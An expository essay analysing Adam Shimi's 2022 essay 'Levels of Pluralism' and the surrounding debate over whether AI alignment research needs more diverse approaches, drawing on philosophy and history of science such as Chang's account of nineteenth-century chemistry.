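# Adam Shimi's "Levels of Pluralism" and the case for diverse approaches in alignment research

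## What Shimi wrote in 2022 and the ideas behind it

"Levels of Pluralism" is an essay on research strategy that Adam Shimi posted on 27 July 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the technical side of AI safety. Shimi uses "pluralism" to mean pursuing several lines of research in parallel. He thought that AI alignment needed many more lines of research than it had. The essay lays groundwork for that view, but he made the argument itself in other posts that year.

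Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes the alignment problem as how to bring AI into line with human values, so that people can rely on it to do what they think it should. Kim divides this into a technical question, how to encode the values, and a normative question about the values themselves. A separate literature on the normative question, called "pluralistic alignment", is about whose values an AI should follow, whereas Shimi's pluralism is about how researchers divide up their work.

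Shimi cares mostly about conceptual alignment research, work on what the problem is and what a solution could look like. In a comment on Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he contrasted it with experiments and empirical questions, which he thought occupied most people then entering the field. Conceptual work can still concern ordinary machine learning. His example is Paul Christiano, who does mostly conceptual work and coined the term "prosaic alignment" for research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with today's methods.

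Shimi did all this at Conjecture, a London startup that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded to scale up alignment research with venture capital. Conjecture's launch notice of April 2022 lists him among the early staff and describes him as previously an independent researcher. He led the epistemology team. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he wrote that the team's task was to figure out how to tackle alignment, why it is hard and how to deal with the difficulties. He looked to the history and philosophy of science for help.

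### The posts in order

- 9 April: Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, defends work on alignment ideas that look insufficient one by one.
- 15 April: Shimi invites applications to Refine, a three-month incubator for new conceptual alignment researchers.
- 6 June: In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) he lists six assumptions of ordinary science that he thinks alignment researchers cannot take for granted.
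- 20 July: *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* gives the reasoning behind Refine.
- 27 July: "Levels of Pluralism" separates four levels at which research can be diverse.
- 29 July: Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) offers one abstract statement of the problem, "unbounded atomic optimization", that different lines of research can share.
- 24 November: In *What I Learned Running Refine* Shimi reports that the incubator missed its target and that he plans no second cohort.

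The first post's date comes from Conjecture's website. Some stored copies of "Levels of Pluralism" have the same text but show its opening question, "When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?", in place of the title.

Shimi had planned a more systematic argument for pluralism. In a footnote to the forum copy of Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that he was "currently finishing a sequence arguing for more pluralism in alignment", which would also supply an abstraction of the alignment problem. In July the posts on pluralism were still "in the works". The abstraction appeared on 29 July, but the sequence arguing for pluralism apparently never did. None of the later posts that link to the page with the footnote looks like a finished version of it, and Shimi does not mention it in the November retrospective. Anyone who wants to assess his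 case therefore has to assemble it from posts he wrote for other purposes, such as explaining an incubator.

### What "Levels of Pluralism" sets out to do

Shimi starts from the idea that "several lines of research" can mean different things. One researcher can use many methods. Several groups can attack the same problem in different ways, or they can disagree about what the problem means in concrete terms. He splits research into four levels (individual, approach, operationalization and problem) and asks when diversity helps at each one. He gives examples of success from both diverse and narrow research, and writes that the point is "not (yet) to argue for pluralism".

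Philosophers of science have reason to welcome this kind of sorting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) says that a general commitment to plurality is not much more informative than a science administrator's commitment to diversity. It takes work to specify which plurality one wants and where.

The essay rests on one large simplification. Shimi lists four practical questions about pluralism:

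- How hard is it for researchers to keep several approaches going?
- How confusing is it for them?
- Does the field have the resources for the ideal amount of diversity?
- How should it bring that diversity about, given its social structures?

He then sets all four aside. He wants to find the ideal strategy for a given state of the evidence, and he expects psychology and sociology to be easier to handle once that strategy is known. He compares this to approximation in physics, which leaves out details, often important ones, to capture the core of a phenomenon.

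Shimi concedes that this may be a mistake, because the social and psychological factors might matter so much that part of them belongs in the ideal answer.

That chance looks fairly high. A field with unlimited researchers could follow every line of research at once. Choosing between one line and many is difficult only because people and money are short. A week earlier, Shimi had called conceptual alignment researchers a scarce resource. An approximation in physics is safe when someone has checked that the neglected terms are small. Nobody had made that check here, and Shimi did not claim to have.

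### Epistemological vigilance

Shimi used the term "epistemological vigilance" for the habit that ought to catch such mistakes: stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. The French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard coined the term, and the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron took it up in *Le métier de sociologue*. Sociologists badly need the habit because they start with folk theories about the society they live in, and because their instruments have assumptions built in. For example, if a researcher chooses three categories and asks children to sort their games into them, the children will comply, and the researcher may take the tidy result as proof that the categories are real.

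Shimi holds that alignment researchers need the same habit, for a different reason. They worry about strong optimization, meaning a system's power to push the world toward some chosen set of states. He names six assumptions that work well in most of science and engineering but that strong optimization puts in doubt.

| Assumption | What researchers normally take for granted | Why Shimi doubts it for alignment |
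|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The forces at work have limits that one can estimate | Nobody knows a limit on an AI's power to change the world, short of the laws of physics |
| Direct access | One can experiment on the thing itself | No AI of the feared strength existed when he wrote, in June 2022 |
| Iteration | After a failure one can try again | A single failure could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable |
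| Closedness | One can study the system apart from its surroundings | A strong optimizer would exploit whatever the simplified model leaves out |
| Newtonian reaction | An intervention has a straightforward, predictable effect | Such systems find other routes to the same result, as a cancer adapts when treatment blocks only some of its signaling pathways |

Each of these doubts also arises in some other field. Geologists and archaeologists lack direct access to what they study, and people who work to prevent nuclear war cannot iterate. Shimi thinks alignment is unusual in facing all six together, and he points out that some make others worse. If nobody can bound an AI's power, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be, so iteration becomes unsafe. Waiting for direct access is then a poor plan too. He asks readers to argue openly about the six assumptions, not to agree that they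 fail, although he adds that Conjecture expected all six to break by default.

Shimi wants diversity partly because it helps researchers stay vigilant about their assumptions. Researchers have to make a general problem concrete before they can work on it, and the choices they make in doing so (their operationalization) carry strong assumptions that they soon stop noticing. A group that has made different choices is well placed to notice those assumptions.

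But if every group may restate the problem as it likes, some will restate it as something easier. Shimi's answer is an abstraction he published on 29 July in *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*. He describes alignment as the problem of dealing with optimization that is unbounded (finite but without a known limit) and atomic (in practice, nobody can interrupt it before it finishes). On Shimi's account, researchers can fill in the details differently and still be working on the same problem. One group may assume neural networks, another a reimplementation of the brain's learning algorithms, and a third may treat the economy as a whole as the dangerous optimizer.

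The abstraction also limits how much disagreement his pluralism allows. Shimi admitted that it mostly assumes the problem is hard. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct its course would reject the "atomic" part, and therefore the shared statement of the problem itself. Shimi was "personally dubious" of that view and thought it closer to wishful thinking than to argument. So he was asking for many approaches to a danger whose general shape he took as given.

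### Kuhn's paradigms and Chang's pluralism

Shimi argues against a view he finds in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which on his reading allows a science only one paradigm at a time. A paradigm is Kuhn's term for the theories, methods and model problems that guide a science. During long periods of what Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it. Results that don't fit accumulate, confidence breaks down, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. Shimi says most people don't go as far as Kuhn but still prefer fewer options, ideally one, because they think there is only one correct answer. He leaves aside whether that reasoning is sound and objects on historical grounds. Outside physics, which he considers an unrepresentative science, he finds parallel lines of research far more common and more important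 than Kuhn's picture suggests.

People often call alignment research "pre-paradigmatic". Shimi dislikes the term, though he grants that it captures the field's constant quarrels over what to do and how. Followers of Kuhn see these quarrels as a stage that a field outgrows by settling on a paradigm, but Shimi suspects that alignment research would lose something by settling early.

Kuhn is an odd opponent for a pluralist because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work helped lead postwar philosophers to see plurality as productive. He can be both an influence on pluralism and an opponent of it, since the diversity he describes comes largely from one paradigm following another, while Shimi wants different approaches pursued at the same time.

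Shimi draws on Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, for diversity at a single time, and takes his chemical examples from Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012). Chang calls his position "active normative epistemic pluralism". It is normative because he argues for how scientists ought to organize their work and doesn't just observe that they work in many ways. It is active because he wants them to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field rather than just tolerate them. It is epistemic because he expects this to produce better knowledge.

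Chang expects two benefits. The benefit of toleration is that different systems produce different valuable results. No system in nineteenth-century electrochemistry was strong in every respect, so chemists who kept several could explain more than chemists who kept one, even where the rival schools had little to do with each other. The benefit of interaction is that systems produce results together. Chang's example is Svante Arrhenius's theory of ions, which drew on three older systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius had contributed charged ions, Rudolf Clausius had contributed the idea that molecules break apart spontaneously, and Michael Faraday had made electrostatic reasoning less dominant. Chang argues that if one of the three had held a monopoly, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough, or at least not in the same form or by the same route. That qualification is fair, but it weakens the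 claim considerably, because chemists might have reached the same theory by another route, and nobody can say whether it would have been longer.

Shimi's case depends mainly on interaction between approaches. When scientists simply want to learn more, separate schools can each contribute their own results. But alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve, and good partial results do not solve it unless someone combines them. In *Productive Mistakes*, Shimi therefore values the existing approaches for the tools and ideas they give to everyone working on the problem. Diversity alone does not produce this interaction. Researchers have to read each other's work, understand each other's terms and be willing to borrow, and "Levels of Pluralism" sets these social matters aside.

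### Temporary or permanent

Pluralists disagree about how long the diversity should last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, crediting the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, distinguishes "competitive" from "compatible" pluralism. In competitive pluralism, a community keeps pursuing rival explanations until it can tell which one is right. In compatible pluralism, the diversity is permanent because the object is complex enough to need more than one kind of explanation. Health inequalities may be an example, since social epidemiologists and molecular epidemiologists explain them at different levels, and neither explanation need replace the other. Some philosophers go further and accept even contradictory models as permanent, arguing that the world lacks the order a single account would require.

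Shimi's texts mostly support temporary pluralism. "In the end you do want to solve the problem, obviously," he writes in *Productive Mistakes*, and he expects most current ideas to be corrected or discarded "except for a small bit". In *How to Diversify* he describes how hard discoveries came from many people's partial evidence, "possibly unified and compressed together at the end". In "Levels of Pluralism" he again hopes for unification, and again qualifies the hope, this time with "potentially". He expects different lines of research to merge, each contributing a piece, whereas competitive pluralists expect one line to win.

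Shimi's hedges leave some room for permanent pluralism, as does his example of classical mechanics. It has three formulations, due to Newton, Lagrange and Hamilton, and he notes that each does best in different contexts. Physicists have been able to keep all three because the formulations agree on the physics. Rival accounts of what makes AI dangerous do not agree in that way, and a developer who has to decide whether a system is safe to run cannot wait indefinitely for them to converge. Temporary pluralism therefore needs a way to tell when a field has explored enough and should commit, and none of the seven posts provides one.

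## The four levels at which research can be diverse

Shimi's levels run from the single researcher up to the choice of problem:

- Individual pluralism is variety in the methods, ideas and analogies that one researcher or one research tradition uses.
- Approach pluralism means several lines of attack on a problem that everyone has made concrete in the same way.
- Operationalization pluralism means several ways of making the problem concrete.
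- Problem pluralism means work on several different problems.

For each of the first three he gives a historical case in which variety helped and another in which researchers did well without it.

### One researcher, many methods

The philosopher of science Adrian Currie, in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores". Because the past leaves patchy traces, these scientists use whatever tool fits the case and adapt it. Shimi borrows Currie's example of a burial at the Maya city of Tikal, where archaeologists in 2004 found the partly cremated remains of two males. The team that reconstructed the event used pathology and the condition of the remains to work out how the two had died, and isotopes to infer where they came from. To understand the ritual, the team used missionaries' reports, oral narratives, the architecture of Maya ruins and surviving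 imagery. They concluded that in the fifth century the people of Tikal dug a pit, filled it with fuel and threw the two in as a sacrifice, possibly alive.

By contrast, Shimi cites Albert Einstein and Ludwig Boltzmann as scientists who made great progress with few methods. He thinks this worked because strong principles guided them, such as Einstein's conviction that action at a distance makes no sense. Einstein complicates the example by describing himself as a methodological opportunist, but Shimi sides with scholars who think he worked in a more focused way than he sometimes claimed. Shimi also concedes that such cases show only that a variety of methods was unnecessary, and that it might still have helped. The same caution applies to his examples of success without diversity at the other levels.

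The philosopher Rogier De Langhe argued earlier, in *Why Should I Adopt Pluralism?*, that pluralism is good for a research community and bad for the individual. He was writing about economics, where many schools compete. He lists seven causes of lasting disagreement. Three affect everyone: data that fit more than one theory, the complexity of the world and the limits of the mind. The other four are a person's place in society and history, experiences, interests and intellectual past. Because these four vary across a community but are fixed for each person, an individual can have good reason to choose one view even when the community has no good reason to favor any. De Langhe adds that someone who accepts rival views at once can no longer use contradictions to find errors.

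De Langhe's objection mostly doesn't apply to Shimi's individual level, because he objects to holding several conflicting positions, while Shimi's omnivores use several methods to support one position. The Tikal team, for example, used six kinds of evidence to support a single account. The two views conflict only if Shimi's "ideas and analogies" include incompatible ones. Even then the conflict is only partial, because De Langhe distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it.

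### Several attacks on the same question

Shimi's case for approach pluralism comes from Hasok Chang's history of electrolysis in *Is Water H2O?* In 1800 chemists found that an electric current passed through water produces hydrogen at the negative electrode and oxygen at the positive one. If the current breaks up water molecules, the two gases ought to appear in the same place, yet they came out inches apart. Chang calls this the "distance problem". Chemists proposed at least four explanations:

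- Johann Wilhelm Ritter denied that water was breaking up. He took water to be an element that forms oxygen when it combines with positive electricity and hydrogen when it combines with negative electricity.
- Gaspard Monge thought that the current removed one constituent from the water around each electrode and left an excess of the other.
- Others supposed that electricity seized one half of a molecule, released the other half as gas, and carried its captive invisibly across to the far electrode.
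- Theodor Grotthuss imagined chains of molecules between the electrodes. The negative electrode takes a hydrogen particle from the nearest molecule, the abandoned oxygen takes one from its neighbor, and so on down the chain, so that gas escapes only at the ends.

None of these won outright, and the puzzle lasted until the 1880s, when Arrhenius arrived at his synthesis, the theory of ions. In that theory, the liquid already contains separate charged particles, so no fragment has to cross from one electrode to the other. Shimi concludes that the question was ill-posed because electrolysis "doesn't split water". That is an overstatement, since electrolysis does use up water and release both gases. The chemists' mistake was to assume that the current splits a molecule in two and somehow carries the halves to opposite electrodes.

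His contrasting case is Newtonian mechanics. After Newton laid down the principles, physicists got so far with that one approach that engineers can use the results to send rockets into space.

Ritter fits badly at the level of approach pluralism, which requires rivals who have made the problem concrete in the same way. Monge and Grotthuss asked how the parts of water separate, but Ritter thought water had no parts, so his theory looks more like a different operationalization. All three share a problem if we word it more loosely, as "why do two gases appear in two places?", but then the level of a disagreement depends on how loosely we word the question.

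### Several versions of the question

The physicist Percy Bridgman introduced operationalization to understand how scientists extend their measurements. Shimi uses the term more broadly for any way of making a problem concrete, and he considers this level crucial but almost invisible.

His example is the formula of water. Nineteenth-century chemists could weigh the substances that combine to form it, and they found about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. They also wanted to know how heavy each atom was and how many of each a molecule contained. If the formula is HₐO_b and a hydrogen atom weighs 1, an oxygen atom must weigh 8a/b, which is 8 for HO and 16 for H₂O. Both formulas fit the measurement, so a chemist needs to know either the formula or the atomic weight to calculate the other.

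Weighing more compounds does not help chemists choose between atomic weights of 8 and 16 for oxygen. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, contains 16 grams of oxygen per gram of hydrogen. A chemist who gives oxygen the weight 8 will write it as HO₂, one who prefers 16 will write it as H₂O₂, and both systems remain consistent.

Chemists escaped this circularity by treating atoms in several different ways at once. Some relied only on combining weights. Others used the volumes of gases. Water yields two volumes of hydrogen for one of oxygen, which suggests H₂O if equal volumes contain equal numbers of atoms, but nobody could check that assumption directly. Others studied which atoms could replace each other in a compound, what electrolysis could separate, or how atoms might be arranged in space. Each method worked well on some substances and needed an extra assumption.

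According to Chang, chemists later used the concept of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, to join several of these systems. Those who studied substitution came to believe that an oxygen atom really binds two hydrogen atoms and a carbon atom four. Their formulas matched those derived from gas volumes well enough to strengthen the case for both, and the tetrahedral model of the carbon atom later added geometry. By the 1860s chemists had agreed on essentially the modern formulas.

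Shimi's example of success with a single operationalization is comparative linguistics. Linguists reconstruct lost parent languages such as Proto-Indo-European by treating similarities between languages as signs of common descent and most differences as the result of sound change. Evidence has since confirmed some of their very specific predictions. Shimi says he was still reading about the subject. He enjoys that the assumption of common descent seems to have come from a biblical explanation by the linguist William Jones, which makes it a productive mistake.

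Not everyone in alignment research accepts that a problem should have several operationalizations. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (johnswentworth, 2022), John Wentworth made finding the right one the central task of most projects. Shimi replied in the comments that there is not always a right one, and that people become attached to a neat one and stop seeing what it misses. Wentworth answered that when there is no right one, the concepts were usually confused to begin with.

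The chemistry example partly supports both views. Early chemists were confused about atoms, and once they resolved the confusion they settled on one set of formulas, as Wentworth would expect. But resolving it took decades of work with several imperfect versions of the question, so a community looking for a single right answer can still need many versions of the question along the way.

### How well the chemistry holds up

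Historians and philosophers dispute Chang's reading of chemistry, but mostly a part of it that Shimi does not use. Chang argues that chemists had no good reason to abandon phlogiston, the substance that many of them had used to explain burning, when they took up Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Jacoby's *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism* describes a continuing exchange in which Kusch prefers a sociological reading of the episode and Klein a deflationary one.

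In *The Tory Interpretation of History*, the historian Michael Gordin (2014) admires Chang's book but objects to judging past chemists by present-day science. Chang suggests that scientists might have found the electron sooner if phlogiston had survived. Gordin replies that nobody can evaluate such a claim without today's physics. He also points out that Chang ignores what chemists would have given up by working on phlogiston. For example, the concept of entropy might have come later.

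That second objection also applies to Shimi's cases. Electrochemists tolerated rival systems and eventually solved the distance problem, but it took them about eighty years. Nobody can repeat the period with one dominant school to see whether that would have taken longer. The episode therefore shows that a field can tolerate rival systems and still succeed, but not that tolerance was the fastest way to succeed.

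The philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer (2013) accepts that competition between the atomic systems was fruitful but thinks Chang exaggerates how clearly the five systems can be told apart. Chang calls them "contemporary fictions". If working chemists moved freely between weights, volumes and substitution, the episode is partly about individuals who used several approaches, and not only about rival operationalizations. Both reviewers also find the material on Ritter thin, and Gordin notes that Chang cites none of Ritter's German writings. The broad history is therefore usable, but it is less certain that each episode belongs to a single level.

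### Veins and scattered bits

Shimi could not find a historical example of successful problem pluralism. He can imagine it helping sometimes but expects it to be the wrong choice most of the time. When researchers can choose among several problems, they will drift to the easier ones. That is fine if the aim is to learn more about the world, but alignment researchers have a specific problem to solve.

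He then puts all four levels into one geometric picture. The problem is a space with many dimensions, and bits of evidence are objects in it. Some are scattered and others cluster in veins, which may be rich or poor. People cannot visualize such a space, so they look at it through operationalizations, which are simplified views that flatten some dimensions and bring out others. Changing the problem means moving to another space.

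| Level | When Shimi expects diversity to pay |
|---|---|
| Individual | The available veins are poor and the bits lie scattered |
| Approach | Evidence lies in more than one place, in several rich veins, scattered areas or both |
| Operationalization | Several views are reasonably productive, even if one is much better than the rest |
| Problem | Evidence in another space is related to evidence in the original one |

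He concludes from this that diversity of approaches and operationalizations will usually bring the most benefit. He rates the individual level lower because he expects many problems to have at least some rich veins.

The vein metaphor explains past successes well, but it is much harder to use in advance. Newtonian mechanics looks like a rich vein because generations of physicists dug there and kept finding things. Nobody has that record at the start of a project. A researcher who has found little may be working a poor vein or may be one step short of a rich one, and the two look the same.

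The conditions also depend on each other. Each view of the space reveals some evidence and hides the rest, so a community with only one operationalization may see a single vein of evidence and conclude that one approach is enough. It would have to try other operationalizations to check. Likewise, it can learn whether several views are productive only by working with several, which is already operationalization pluralism. This is a decent argument for some variety early on, but it doesn't help in deciding how much or when to stop.

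Shimi's condition for operationalizations is also very generous, since he would keep the weaker views even when one view is far more productive. That makes sense if the weaker views reveal evidence that people using the best one would miss, and if there are enough people to work on all of them. When people are scarce, each person working with a weaker view is one fewer working with the best one, a tradeoff he sets aside. He acknowledges that the model isn't ready for use, and writes that the next "massive" step is to turn its criteria into something one can apply to a field like alignment.

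Shimi's four levels all concern the content of research, and none covers the funders and institutions that choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, treats the social organization of science as one of four main areas in the debate about pluralism. De Langhe advises pluralists to focus on this area, designing structures such as editorial boards, conferences and science policy so that different views have room, rather than trying to convert individual scientists. On his account, a field can be fully pluralist even if each researcher stubbornly holds a single view. Such a field could also be pluralist in Shimi's terms, at the approach level.

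### A new version of the problem, or a different problem

Shimi wants variety in operationalizations but distrusts variety in problems, so his advice is only useful to someone who can tell the two apart. This is hard in alignment, and researchers were arguing about it that same month. Wentworth wrote that the most common failure among alignment researchers was to look for clever ways to avoid the hard parts. He said many proposed to leave those parts to some future AI and "just" align that AI, while others argued there was no time for them and carried on without addressing them.

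Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar complaint on 12 July 2022 after going through a series of current plans. For him, the hard part was what he calls the "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities start to carry over to a wide range of new situations but its alignment does not. He thought that most of the field, measured by hours of work, was not trying to solve the problems he expected to be fatal and was "wandering off in some other direction".

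Soares doubted that Wentworth's research program would succeed, but he counted it as a real attempt. He wrote that if people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated programs of that kind, he would start to think the odds were favorable, even while doubting each one. He objected to programs aimed at something else, not to variety itself.

Shimi's answer is unbounded atomic optimization, a shared statement of the problem that he published in a post for Conjecture on 29 July. In the post, each line of research adds an assumption to this statement. Prosaic alignment assumes that the AI is a neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI instead assumes that the AI uses the learning algorithms of the human neocortex. Neither has to assume that an AI will suddenly improve itself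 at enormous speed, since an AI might also be impossible to interrupt because stopping it would require worldwide coordination.

The added assumptions narrow the problem and give researchers more to work with. Someone who assumes the AI is a neural network can ask, for example, how it might interfere with its own training. Shimi also describes other routes from the abstraction to a research program, such as studying one way of intervening without specifying how the AI works, or starting from a tool the researcher trusts, as Vanessa Kosoy does with the mathematical theory of learning.

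The abstraction also excludes the ways people "align" companies through incentives and domestic animals through breeding. Shimi counts these as different problems because the changes happen slowly enough for people to correct course. He warns that a supposed special case of alignment may likewise turn out to be "a completely different problem". He thinks machine-learning researchers sometimes solve a purely bounded problem and have no explanation of how the result would help with an unbounded one.

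Stuart Armstrong's research is a good test case because both Shimi and Soares discuss it. Armstrong studies how an AI should extend its goals when its picture of the world changes. Shimi lists this among the operationalizations of his abstraction, and Soares says it sounds potentially promising. In practice, though, Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman had built a benchmark for image classifiers. A face's expression always matches the word written on it in the labeled pictures, but not always in the unlabeled ones. The classifier should notice that its labels could have meant either feature and ask a human about, say, a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

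That could be alignment on a small scale, or it could be another problem. An image classifier has no unbounded influence on anything, so the benchmark looks like the bounded work Shimi warns against. But Armstrong does explain how it would help. He expects the experiments to produce theoretical insights, and he plans to extend them to language models and other agents. Soares thought asking for labels was a sensible tool to have, but he did not see how it would help anyone point a far more capable system at a chosen goal. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write his review, compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

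Shimi's abstraction does help here, because the two sides can use it to identify their disagreement, which is about whether a result about ambiguous pictures would still hold for a system that nobody can bound or interrupt. It cannot settle that disagreement, since the answer depends on how such systems will behave. Almost any project could pass if researchers only had to give an account of the connection, since they can nearly always write one, but requiring a correct account means they must already know a good deal about the solution.

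The abstraction also depends on the assumption, as Shimi admits, that the problem is hard. To a researcher who expects gradual progress, work on today's correctable systems addresses alignment as it will actually arise, but by Shimi's test it replaces the problem with an easier one. The test can therefore identify drift among people who already agree about the danger, but when people disagree about it, accusing someone of drift just restates the disagreement.

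## The argument that alignment needs more approaches, premise by premise

Shimi never set out his argument step by step. One can reconstruct it from Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes* and his July post on the reasoning behind Refine, though the division into premises is not his:

1. No current approach to alignment looks sufficient.
2. People have usually solved hard problems by combining ideas that were partly wrong.
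3. Each angle on a problem yields less the longer people work on it, and no researcher is good at every angle.
4. Alignment is a hard problem of this kind.

Therefore more people should work on alignment, from more angles.

### Whether the current approaches fall short

Shimi wrote in April 2022 that he wouldn't bet on any current proposal. He reviewed seven research agendas, giving a doubt about each and a reason to continue it. One was "eliciting latent knowledge", the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get an AI to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with how the center stated the problem and with every proposed solution, but he valued the discussion because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't. Another was Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. Shimi doubted that developers would build such an AI before one based on ordinary machine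 learning, but he thought Byrnes had found a robust way to apply results from neuroscience to alignment.

These verdicts are each one sentence long. Even if they are all correct, they show only that no single approach is enough, and a combination of existing approaches might still be enough.

Roman Leventov quoted Shimi's call for far more approaches and disagreed with it. Given short timelines and limited resources, he thought the best number of conceptual approaches was five to seven, or even fewer. He wrote this in the discussion below *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (Leventov, 2023), which asked a program that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors to teach more philosophy of science.

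*For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* argues that any theory simple enough to compute with will miss part of what people value, so researchers should apply several together instead of looking for the one that solves alignment. It illustrates this with made-up figures: one theory might capture 90 percent of the complexity of human values, a second might bring the total to 95 and a third to 97. It favors theories that are scientifically sound, that laboratories or influential researchers have already taken up, and that engineers can build into software. It considers it very unlikely that all the existing theories share a blind spot.

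An organizer replied that the program did not endorse "maximizing originality" either, and that good original research takes broad knowledge, technical depth and careful thought about how one knows things. The organizer personally disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, and saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. The organizer also worried about investing too much in approaches modeled on human minds, since a language model might think more like an "alien god". Leventov answered that he saw no major gap that only a totally new approach could fill.

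The organizer's worry is about the kind of blind spot that Leventov thinks unlikely, because Leventov's portfolio consists of theories of cognition and human values. His percentages make sense for a problem in which small gaps do little harm. Shimi fears strong optimizers, which would exploit whatever a model leaves out, so for him the missing 3 percent could matter more than the other 97. Both want several approaches, but they disagree about whether the existing ones all miss the same thing, and neither has much evidence.

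### Partly wrong ideas in the history of science

Shimi took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later worked on the two men's conjecture to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Besides the chemists' work on ions and atomic weights, Shimi cites Copernicus, whose sun-centered astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and Einstein, who drew on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism. He also borrows from the investor Paul Graham the habit of asking what a lame-sounding idea could grow into before looking for its flaws.

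All of these are successes, so they don't show how often an unpromising idea becomes a great theory. The chance could be almost zero even if every great theory began that way. A commenter under *Productive Mistakes* bet that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too" and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had anything recognizable in common. Shimi had already granted that most such ideas would be garbage, but he didn't count the failures or find a way to recognize the good mistakes early. We can't get advice out of the history without doing one or the other.

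A commenter also noted that ideas in alignment have to help with its one fixed problem, not just be useful for something. Some of Shimi's examples do badly by this standard. He mentions that computer science emerged from an arid debate over the foundations of mathematics, but the people in that debate weren't trying to found computer science. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did solve a fixed problem, but the crucial idea came from Taniyama and others who were working on a different one, and Shimi usually expects work on different problems to be a distraction. The chemists are better examples, since they solved the puzzles they started with.

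### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Two weeks after Shimi's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to sort promising ideas from unpromising ones. Ngo (2022) wrote in *Intuitions about solving hard problems* that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights. He wanted anyone proposing an alignment technique to point to the part surprising or novel enough to solve the problem even if alignment turns out to be quite hard.

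Shimi liked having an explicit test but thought this one too strict. He predicted that the history of any great solution, traced back far enough, includes a crucial step that did not look like the right kind of thing at the time. He accused Ngo of hindsight bias, since an insight looks cleaner once the finished theory is known. Some insights also change what counts as an answer, as when Galileo had to redefine rest and movement before a moving Earth made sense. Shimi called all this an empirical prediction and asked for counterexamples.

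Ngo replied that he was "a fan of productive mistakes" and suggested that they might be talking past each other. He mainly wanted researchers to distinguish between having an insight that could plausibly solve alignment and making very little progress but having no better idea, because newcomers often idealize established researchers and knowing which was the case would save them time. Ngo had spent a long time working through one colleague's posts before he identified the assumption he disagreed with. He rejected the charge of hindsight bias because he had been thinking of Darwin's and Einstein's first insights, which took months or years, and in Darwin's case decades, to become mature theories.

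Shimi agreed about the labels. He still opposed using the test to decide which directions to pursue, because that would kill many productive mistakes "in the bud". Researchers can therefore require honesty about an idea's progress without rejecting ideas that have made little. But this doesn't help a funder choose among ten honest, unpromising proposals with money for only two.

### Diminishing returns, and whether alignment resembles the historical cases

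People in the field sometimes ask which alignment researcher they would most like ten copies of. Shimi thinks the question misses the point, because the copies would all be good at finding the same kind of evidence. He notes that Henri Poincaré was a better mathematician than Einstein, but Einstein had a knack for seeing what physicists' existing knowledge implied.

Diminishing returns are plausible in the long run, but in a small field they may set in late, because the second and third person on a neglected idea can contribute more than the first, who has nobody to find their errors. Leventov also accepts diminishing returns, and uses them to argue for spreading people over a handful of established theories. Diminishing returns are a reason to leave a crowded approach, but they don't determine whether it's better to join another existing approach or invent a new one.

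Shimi thinks alignment is hard in the relevant way because it puts six assumptions in doubt. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written widely on AI, questioned the whole comparison with science in a comment to Ngo. He wrote that alignment researchers are trying to make something, whereas scientists try to understand something that already exists. Engineers achieved spaceflight by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. If Drexler is right, alignment still needs many contributions, but most of them should fit a shared design. Rival accounts of what the problem is would then be less useful than they were to the chemists.

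Alignment research also has a deadline, which Shimi assumed was 5 to 15 years from 2022. By comparison, chemists took about eighty years to solve the distance problem in electrolysis. Shimi conceded that fundamental science has historically been too slow, but proposed that researchers find ways to speed it up, for example by studying what delayed past discoveries. That would itself take research, which might not finish in time.

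### Pushing for variety

A commenter under *Productive Mistakes* pointed out that even if all four premises hold, it might be a mistake to push for variety. The worlds in which alignment goes well probably contain many approaches, but that may be because many people thought about the problem in a principled way and came to different conclusions. If funders or mentors aim at variety directly, they may get "wacky approaches that abandoned too much principled thinking too early". The commenter admitted to having done this at times. They supported places where people can develop new approaches, and doubted only that individual researchers should choose their work with variety in mind.

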